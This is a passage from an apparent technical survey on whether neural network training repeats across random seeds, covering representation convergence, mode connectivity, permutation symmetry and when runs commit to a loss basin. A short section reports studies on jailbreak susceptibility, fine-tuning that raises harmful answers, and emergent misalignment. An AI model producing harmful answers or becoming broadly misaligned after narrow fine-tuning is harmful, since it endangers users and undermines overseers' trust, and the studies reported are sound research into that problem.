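Repeated pretraining is a more demanding test than repeated fine-tuning because each run starts from scratch, whereas fine-tuned copies of one model start with almost all their weights in common. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the five existing ones at the smaller sizes of Pythia, an openly available family of language models. The result was ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

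Accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, but individual answers agreed only moderately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On multiple-choice questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, two models with this κ give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. κ had been higher, about 0.7, after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models were then all giving the same wrong default answers. Populations that have not yet left a neutral plateau can look repeatable for a similar reason.

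Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size through training. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. They compared the probabilities p from one seed with the probabilities q from another by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

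D = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s. At first all the models gave every token about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike, as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while learning to use the preceding text. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the", and least on rare words.

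The loss fell throughout, even while the models were diverging. Similarly, two walkers who start together 10 kilometres from a town and stop 3 kilometres from it on opposite sides are both closer to the town but 6 kilometres apart.

Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each run by statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance, and sorted its saved versions into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left one state early, skipped the next and later fell back, and these irregularities began long before their test scores dropped. Even so, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. It explained final performance well only at the size with the two outliers, so it may detect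 failed runs without distinguishing much between normal ones.

### When the average hides two groups

Training from different seeds can also produce some runs that acquire an ability and others that do not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from 200 seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

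They found the same split in grammar. To turn "the dog that can swim does bark" into a question, a speaker moves "does", which belongs to the main clause. A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "can the dog that swim does bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, although other training sentences favoured one or the other. When 10 per cent of those sentences favoured the correct rule, average accuracy on a test that separates the rules was about 80 per cent. But some of the 80 seeds scored about zero, and the rest scored between 80 and 100 per cent.

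Suppose that a share p of seeds acquires an ability. Two seeds then match, with both having it or both lacking it, with probability

P₂ = p² + (1 − p)²

If a training run learns an ability with probability p, two seeds agree with probability 0.96 when p is 0.02 or 0.98, but only 0.5 when p is 0.5. Seeds therefore usually agree when an ability is nearly out of reach or nearly certain, and differ most in between. Zhao and colleagues found that p often rises gradually as networks grow. A researcher who trains one network at each size may still see a sudden jump, because one run failed and the next succeeded.

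Marking test answers right or wrong can create false jumps, so the researchers also measured the loss on those answers, which varies continuously, and still found the two groups. The loss on the training task formed a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so it did not show the split.

The evidence from larger language models is less direct. To avoid full pretraining, Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with 500 million weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times. When one tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, some runs scored near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Much of the difference came from whether a run had learned to answer in the required format. With more exam data, or with a model three times as large, all the runs learned it. These experiments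 show that runs of a language model can split this way, but not how often full pretraining runs do.

### Do networks form the same internal representations?

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that representations in different networks are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. As vision models and language models grow, their representations become more similar in which inputs they place close together, even though one kind of model receives pictures and the other text. Convergence of this kind is a stronger claim than repeatability across seeds, because it covers networks with different designs and data.

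Suppose researchers have 1,024 captioned pictures. They can find each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then count how many match. If four of the ten match on average, the neighbour overlap is 0.4, while chance would give about 0.01. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities across all pairs of items.

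*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can raise these scores. Representations with more numbers per input get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to have a pair that scores high by chance.

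To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. If τ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, a raw score s becomes

s_cal = (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 therefore falls to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement.

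*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The researchers therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks share. Agreement on these links also grew with model size after correction. Agreement on both links and neighbours weakened when the researchers required distances to match as well. On this evidence, networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

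Researchers still disagree about whether networks' representations converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, which leaves global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but sees no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores cannot establish what a representation is about, so two networks might agree because they have picked up the same accidental correlations. Networks trained on overlapping data may also resemble each other because they share a source, as related proteins do.

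When only the seed changes, how much repeats also depends on what is measured. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine Pythia models, each with 70 million weights, trained from different seeds. It took a set of features that described one model's representations well and applied it to the others. At most layers the features did worse than guessing the average, but after the representations were rotated, they accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variation. The models had arranged their inputs in nearly the same way but in different orientations, like two maps of a town with north in different directions. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones, so the orientation appears to be due to chance.

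Networks trained from different seeds can still learn partly different features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that on unfamiliar data, the combined representations of several separately trained networks were much more useful than those of one larger network. If the networks had all learned the same features, combining their representations should have added little.

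### Does safety-relevant behaviour repeat?

The few existing studies suggest that broad tendencies repeat better than details. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several language models on ordinary data, five times each with different seeds. Fine-tuning always made the models more likely to give harmful answers, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which harmful requests a model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data, and that repeating the run from the same seed hardly restores the same pattern of refusals.

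Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to prevent this in one such fine-tune by changing the learning-rate schedule. No strong run matched the original's training loss and also behaved better overall. This hints that the misalignment is hard to avoid in that setting, but the study varied the schedule, not the seed.

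### Few developers train a large model twice

The main obstacle to repeating training from several seeds is the amount of computation it takes. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their initial weights, which is rare at that size. Each took about 15,000 hours of processor time, according to Chang and colleagues, so training all ten on a single processor would have taken about 17 years. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that even studies comparing training methods at 1 to 8 billion weights seldom repeat runs from different seeds. In its own experiments, one set-up with 1.3 billion weights trained successfully from two seeds and failed from a third.

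A single run can make a method look better or worse than it is. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial languages first helps it learn a natural one. Across three runs with identical set-ups, this earlier training sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another.

Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than training from scratch. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek three times, each time from a different seed. The differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the study tested. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length, but the share of questions they never answered in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

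It is unclear whether larger models are more repeatable. Larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, and larger networks acquired some of the abilities Zhao studied more reliably. But the larger BERT varied more than the smaller one, and the only two failed Pythia runs were at the largest size. A small number of runs can also miss rare outcomes. If one run in ten turns out very differently, three runs will all look normal 73 per cent of the time.

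## Are separately trained solutions connected?

Two seeds can produce networks that have almost the same loss but very different weights. The two networks might lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape, much as populations can end on separate peaks, or they might lie far apart in one long valley. The simplest check is to follow a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss on the way. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier between networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ as

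B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }

where α runs from 0 to 1. The term in square brackets changes steadily from one end's loss to the other's, so the barrier is the furthest that the loss rises above that level.

The toy network with two weights has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero, so the network always outputs 0 and its loss is 1, which is the height of the barrier.

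### Bending the path

Straight lines between separately trained networks usually cross regions of high loss. In 2018 two groups independently found that curved paths can avoid these regions.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the path itself. In the simplest version, the path has two straight segments that meet at a bend, and the bend is a full set of weights θ that starts halfway between the two trained networks. The ends stay fixed. At each step, the computer picks a random point on the path, calculates the slope of the loss there, and moves the bend slightly in the direction that lowers the loss at that point. On the first segment, the point at position t has weights

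φ(t) = (1 − 2t)ŵ₁ + 2tθ

where ŵ₁ is the first trained network and t runs from 0 to 0.5. A point near the trained network depends little on the bend and so moves it only a little. After many steps, the loss is low along the whole path.

Garipov and colleagues also used a smooth curve controlled by one movable point. The table gives the results for this curve as the percentage of test pictures that the networks labelled wrongly. The networks were image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

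| Network and data | Worse of the two ends | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

Random guessing would give 90 per cent errors on CIFAR-10 and 99 per cent on CIFAR-100, so the worst networks on the straight lines are nearly useless. The VGG-16 curves avoid these high errors although they are only about one and a half times as long as the lines. The curves are also not unique. Two searches for a path between the same two VGG-16 networks produced bends 29.6 units apart in weight space, compared with 50 units between the networks themselves.

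Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to study how molecules change shape. They placed a chain of networks on the straight line between two solutions. They then moved each network downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it could not slide towards either solution. They spaced the networks out again after each step and added new ones where the loss between neighbours was still high.

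Along the resulting paths, the test error of deep networks rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100. The training loss also rose. For one network on CIFAR-10, it went from 0.0008 at the ends of the path to 0.0046 at the highest point, which is nearly six times as high but still far below the loss of an untrained network, about 2.3. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.04 to 0.30. These figures are upper limits, because a path with a smaller rise may exist.

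Paths between networks can be joined. If the loss never exceeds 0.02 along a path from network A to B, and never exceeds 0.03 along a path from B to C, then it never exceeds 0.03 along the route from A to C through B. Nine paths from one network to nine others therefore limit the loss along a route between each of the 45 pairs among the ten.

*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) extended these results by finding paths with reasonably high accuracy between networks trained by different methods. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found low-loss regions with many dimensions that join several networks at once. A more recent path-finding method also works on newer designs, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and compact transformers, and is more consistent than earlier methods.

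### Why would there be a path?

A network usually has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. In the toy network, fitting one example requires w₁w₂ = 1. That is one equation for two weights, so the solutions form a curve. In general, if N weights must satisfy M independent equations, they can change in N − M directions while the fit stays perfect. Suppose a network with a million weights has to produce ten exact outputs for each of 50,000 pictures. This gives 500,000 equations, so the solutions would typically form a surface with 500,000 dimensions.

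We cannot tell from the count whether the surface is in one piece. For example, the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. No path of zero loss joins them, because any path between them passes through a point where a weight is zero, and the product there is 0 instead of 1.

In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) counted the separate pieces that make up the set of perfect solutions for linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix of weights after another. If the network has l layers of equal width and the data require every matrix to be invertible, there are 2^(l−1) pieces, whatever the width. For example, with three layers of one weight each, the solutions satisfy w₁w₂w₃ = 1, so w₁ and w₂ can take any nonzero values, which determine w₃. The lines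 w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 divide the plane of w₁ and w₂ into four quarters, so the solutions form four pieces.

A skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers, can join some of the pieces. If it bypasses the first two layers here, the condition becomes w₃(w₁w₂ + 1) = 1. Then w₁ and w₂ can take any values except those on the curve w₁w₂ = −1, which divides the plane into only three regions. Skip connections are common in modern networks, but this count applies only to the smallest case.

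Even solutions in the same piece can have a high barrier on the straight line between them. The toy solutions (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) lie on the same branch and compute the same function. Halfway between them, the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, their product is about 25.5, and the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues proved that such barriers can be arbitrarily high in a broad class of networks. In practice, training tends to keep the weights of successive layers balanced, so it rarely produces solutions as lopsided as (100, 0.01).

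Spare units help to connect solutions in nonlinear networks. Draxler and colleagues give the example of a small network with two hidden units, A and B, that do different jobs. In a second solution, the two units have swapped jobs, and every path between the solutions passes through networks that make mistakes. Adding a third unit, C, with an outgoing weight of zero allows A and B to swap jobs without changing the network's output. C's incoming weights first change to match B's, and then B's outgoing weight shifts gradually to C. B no longer affects the output, so it can take over A's job in the same way, after which A takes over B's original job from C.

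Connectedness is harder to prove for realistic networks. Zhao and colleagues review a theorem that the low-loss region is connected in certain networks whose first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. For CIFAR-10, that would mean more than 50,000 units, far more than the networks in these experiments had.

### Ten units in 3,628,800 orders

Swapping hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function a network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten different units can be ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, so a network with one such hidden layer has that many equivalent versions with different weights. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 equivalent versions.

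Training normally favors no particular order of the units in a layer, because their initial weights all come from the same random distribution. Two runs that learned the same ten units would have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of putting them in the same order. A difference in order alone can create a barrier. Suppose one unit responds to the first of two inputs, with weights (1, 0), and another responds to the second, with weights (0, 1). If the second run has these units in the opposite order, both units have weights (0.5, 0.5) at the midpoint between the two runs, so the network can no longer distinguish the two inputs.

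Entezari and colleagues conjectured that nearly all barriers between trained solutions come from differences in the order of their hidden units. Under this conjecture, if the networks are wide enough, the units in most solutions can be reordered so that the straight line between any two solutions has almost no barrier.

Entezari and colleagues could not check every order of a network's units, so they tested indirectly whether separate training runs differ only in that order. They took one trained network, shuffled its units at random to make many copies, and measured the barriers between the copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers behaved much like the barriers between networks trained from different seeds. This is consistent with the idea, but the similarity could also have another cause, and the test did not show that reordering the units would remove the barriers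 between separately trained networks.

Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the right order directly, using three methods:

- **Matching activations** pairs the units that respond most similarly to the training data. Fast algorithms can find the best pairing for each layer.
- **Matching weights** pairs units with similar connections and needs no data. A unit's connections depend on the order of the layers on either side, so the method reorders one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to minutes.
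- **Learning the order** searches for the arrangement that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint. This gave the best results but took far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Matching weights also removed it between wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a first for separately trained ResNets. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the barrier fell by 67 per cent. Barriers also remained between ResNets of ordinary width and between networks early in training.

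These failures do not refute the conjecture, because it concerns wide networks and the methods may have missed a better order. Ainsworth and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because there are so many possible orders. They did construct two good solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line, but ordinary training probably would not find them. The conjecture is therefore about which solutions training finds as well as about the landscape.

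Wider networks do not always have lower barriers. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu derived a double descent for networks with one hidden layer, in which the barrier after matching falls, rises and falls again as width grows.

Barriers can remain between deep networks even after their units are well matched, because averaging the networks weakens the signals inside them. If two matched units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75, and this reduction can build up over many layers. Rescaling the signals lowers the barrier further.

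The conjecture also requires more than matching two networks. Networks B and C might each match A after reordering but still have a barrier between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes matching pairs of networks from matching many at once, and notes that most of the evidence concerns pairs. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the way Ainsworth and colleagues merge several networks. Their method matches each network to the average of the others, but that average may have a high loss. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs and then merging the results.

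Differences in the order of units cannot explain every barrier between networks. The fine-tuned copies of BERT that relied on grammar lay in a separate loss basin from those that relied on shared words, although all of them started with the same pretrained units in the same order. The barrier between these two groups probably reflects a difference in what they had learned.

If separate runs order their units differently, designers could also give each unit a fixed identity, for example by setting some of its weights to random constants that are the same in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, show why this sometimes fails. Suppose one unit cannot receive the first input, but the second input is always a tenth as large as the first. The unit can still do the same job by giving the second input a weight ten times as large. Training tends to favour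 small weights, so another unit will usually do that job in every run. If the two inputs were always equal, the blocked unit would not need a larger weight, and either unit might do the job. Whether separate runs produce the same order therefore depends on the data as well as the design.

### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have further symmetries. Their attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the others, can be swapped like ordinary units. Inside a head, the attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and adjusting the other to cancel it leaves the scores unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes these symmetries and notes that some methods of encoding word order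 restrict them.

Reordering units cannot undo such a change, because the change mixes units together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore considers four increasingly broad kinds of matching: reordering, limited mixing, rotations and reflections, and any invertible transformation. The kind allowed depends on the part of the network. Reordering alone would have missed most of the similarity between the nine small Pythia models, whose representations agreed only after rotation.

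A broader set of symmetries also weakens the claim that the solutions are connected. Transforming a network by a symmetry preserves the function it computes but moves its weights away from the point where training ended. If researchers may transform one network in more ways before measuring the loss along the line between the two, they can infer less from a low barrier about where the two runs ended.

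### Why does training stay near the ends?

Training rarely moves along the low-loss paths that join so many solutions. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2026) found a reason for this in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and connected the trained networks with Draxler's method. The loss along the paths was flat and often slightly lower than at the ends. But the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move off the path, increased sharply away from the ends.

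Imagine a valley with a level floor whose walls close in towards the middle. Let y be the position along the valley, x the distance from the centre of the floor, and g(y) the steepness of the walls. The loss is

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

At x = 0 the loss is zero everywhere, so nothing pushes a network along the valley. But training uses small batches of data, which give noisy estimates of the slope, and this noise keeps knocking the weights up the walls. At a given distance from the centre, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so each correction also moves the weights a little towards the wider part. If T is the strength of the noise, the average of x² is T/g(y), and the average push along the valley is proportional to

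−T × g′(y)/g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls steepen. The push points towards the wider part and disappears without noise. Physicists call it an entropic force, and Di Carlo and colleagues call the narrow stretch an entropic barrier. T is roughly proportional to the learning rate (the step size) divided by the batch size, so cutting the batch from 256 examples to 16 makes the noise about 16 times as strong.

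To test this in real networks, the researchers started training from points inside a path and returned the weights to the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly towards it, and took longer when they started farther from it. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts. It was also stronger with Adam and momentum, two other common training methods.

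The falling loss probably doesn't explain the rise in curvature on its own, because the loss fell only near the ends of the path and then stayed about level, while the curvature kept rising. Di Carlo and colleagues also found that curvature rose on straight lines between networks that had shared the early part of their training, and they repeated that result with another ResNet and with CIFAR-100.

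The path experiment shows which way noise pushes a network along the path, but not where the network would go if it were free to leave. When the researchers did not return the weights to the path, the networks moved off it in other directions. The experiment also used only image classifiers, and its method of finding paths may favour some regions over others. An entropic barrier makes a crossing very unlikely, but not impossible. Large populations on a neutral network likewise tend to avoid its narrow ridges.

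### Do networks on the same path give the same answers?

The networks along a path between two real trained networks compute different functions, unlike those on one branch of the toy curve w₁w₂ = 1, which all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a ResNet-164 at one end of a path with those of a second network further along it. Averaging helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. It began to reduce the error when the second network was about 10 per cent of the way along. By 40 per cent, the pair did as well as averaging the two separately trained networks at the ends.

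They also averaged the predictions of 50 networks spread along such a path. The error was 21.0 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent when they averaged only the two end networks. The networks in between must therefore have made useful predictions that neither end network made. Networks along a low-loss path fit the training data about equally well, but their predictions for new pictures can still differ.

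## When does a training run commit to one basin?

Two networks trained from different seeds usually have a loss barrier between them, but two copies of one network that separate just before the last training step have almost none, because they have no time to move apart. At some point during training, then, the remaining random choices must stop affecting which loss basin a run ends in. Researchers look for that point by restarting training from checkpoints saved at different times, much as Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from saved samples to look for the origin of citrate use.

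Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced this forking experiment in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier for k steps, for many values of k, and made two copies of it each time. Each copy then finished training with its own data order and its own random changes to the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the finished copies, and counted the copies as connected if the error at every point was less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

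| Network | Pictures | Forks stay connected from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that separated at the very start had identical initial weights, but for every network except LeNet, the error between them still rose to the level of random guessing. Differences in the data order and the alterations were therefore enough to send the copies to different basins, but only early in training.

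Copies that fork later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same result. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the fork, no matter when it occurred. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

The exact point of commitment is less certain for the larger networks because it depends on which pictures are used to measure error. The table uses test pictures. On the training pictures, ResNet-50 forks became connected later, and Inception-v3 forks did not become connected at any point the researchers tried. The barrier also shrinks gradually, so the point of commitment depends on the 2-point cutoff too.

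Commitment also affected how well small networks could train. When Frankle and colleagues deleted about five sixths of ResNet-20's weights and retrained the rest from their initial values, the smaller network was 3.2 points less accurate than the full one, and its forks had barriers between them. Retraining from weights saved slightly later in training removed both problems.

### How small a disturbance is enough?

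In Frankle's experiment, the copies received different data at every step after the fork, so the separation could have come from steady noise or from one small early difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies exactly the same data in the same order and changed one copy's weights once, so any later difference must come from that change.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the start of training by only 0.01 per cent of their initial scale led to a large barrier by the end. Changing a single weight was enough to cause one. The same changes caused much smaller barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10 per cent of the initial scale produced any barrier.

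Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, the way small gaps do in the chaotic systems that the name "butterfly effect" suggests. Kwok and colleagues made the start of training less sensitive by using larger batches, a wider and shallower network, or a slower initial rise in the learning rate. Combining the last two helped more but did not remove the barriers.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two copies had learned the same units in a different order. Their attempt to match the units did not lower the barriers at all. They take this as a sign that the copies compute different functions, although a better search might still find an order that lowers them.

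Language models also seem to settle on a basin early. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 language models, four from each of eight seeds. In three of the four models from each seed, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, about 2 per cent of the way through training. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a new passage of ordinary prose predicted it better than models that had not, but by the end of training the researchers could detect no difference.

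The weights still ended up far from those of the undisturbed run, at 44 per cent of the typical distance between seeds, but the barrier between the two runs was only 3 per cent of the typical barrier between seeds. So the disturbance had moved the network a long way within its basin. Speck and Shepard tested only one moment, so the experiment does not show how much earlier the run had committed to its basin, or whether a larger disturbance at step 200 would have changed it.

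Predictions can remain sensitive to tiny changes for much longer. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made such changes to a language model with 77 million weights, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same data for another 1,000 steps. The copies disagreed about the most likely next token 27 per cent of the time if the change came at step 2,000 of 5,000, and 1 to 1.5 per cent of the time if it came at step 4,000. Their average losses differed by at most 0.06 in both cases.

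In two further seeds, the most sensitive points came at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so the timing varies between runs. The effect was much weaker in a model with about 1.5 billion weights, where copies disagreed on about 2 per cent of tokens. Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers, so the copies may have stayed in one basin while their predictions changed.

### Ridges on a mountainside

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, explain the difference between early and late forks by imagining two hikers walking down a mountain in fog. If the hikers lose each other near the top, they may finish with the mountain between them. If they lose each other lower down, they are already on the same side, and only a small ridge can separate them.

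To test this, Singh and colleagues measured the error at points between two ResNet-20 copies throughout training. Copies that separated at the start had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout. Copies that separated after one or two epochs descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower, lasting ridge appeared between them. Copies that separated at epoch 15 had only a slight rise in error between them. Copies that separated early also diverged more in direction, as the model predicts.

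The height of a ridge should depend on how far apart the copies end. Near a minimum, the loss rises by about ½hx² at distance x, where h is the curvature. If two minima are a distance d apart and have the same curvature along the line between them, the midpoint is d/2 from each, which gives a barrier of about

B ≈ ½h(d/2)² = hd²/8

Copies that end twice as far apart should therefore have a barrier four times as high. Such predictions were roughly the right size for ResNet-20, but they can be far off because the formula uses only the curvature at the ends. Singh and colleagues give the toy loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, each with a curvature of 8. The formula predicts a barrier of 8 × 2²/8 = 4, but the loss at the midpoint is only 1.

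A curved path can usually avoid these ridges, so they do not enclose a basin as real ridges might. The abstract of a later ICML talk, *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, still lists defining the ridges mathematically as future work.

Yunis links commitment to the directions in which each layer's weights stretch their input most. These directions stabilize earlier in training than the others, and copies that share them tend to be linearly connected. In Di Carlo and colleagues' forked networks, changes in curvature along the line between copies became more important relative to changes in loss late in training, so noise may help keep late copies apart even without a loss barrier.

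### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained network is a forking experiment with a very late fork. If pretraining has already committed the network to a basin, all the copies should end in that basin, even though they train on new data.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Two copies fine-tuned on the same task had no barrier between them and made similar mistakes. Two networks trained on the task from scratch did have a barrier, even when they started from the same random weights. On clip art, the fine-tuned copies ended 178 units apart in weight space, and the networks trained from scratch ended 822 units apart. On X-rays, these distances differed much less (200 and 255), so distance alone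 does not show whether two networks share a basin.

A shared basin lets researchers average the weights of several networks. If the barrier between two networks is zero, the network halfway between them has a loss no higher than the average of their losses, and it takes no more compute to run than either one. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes a wider use, combining networks that started from one base model but learned different tasks. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons to expect averaging to work for modern language models: their long shared training and their large number of spare weights.

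Neither reason is a guarantee. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks withstood far larger disturbances than untrained ones, and that image classifiers became more stable the longer they were pretrained. Longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. On two of the tasks used to fine-tune BERT, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable when it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Averaging more than two networks can also fail, because three networks can be connected in pairs and still have higher loss in the middle of the triangle they form.

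*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger language models keep their abilities when random noise is added to their pretrained weights, up to some limit, and that harmless fine-tuning tends to stay within that limit. The paper calls the region within the limit a basin, but tolerance to noise around one model is a different property from low loss along the straight line between two models.

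### Twelve copies of BERT in a separate basin

The clearest exception to the rule that fine-tuned copies share a basin is a set of 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the barriers between these copies on ordinary test questions and used an algorithm to sort the copies into groups, and 12 of the 100 formed a separate group.

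| | Larger group (88) | Smaller group (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy when sentences share words but not meaning | 30.1% | 9.6% |

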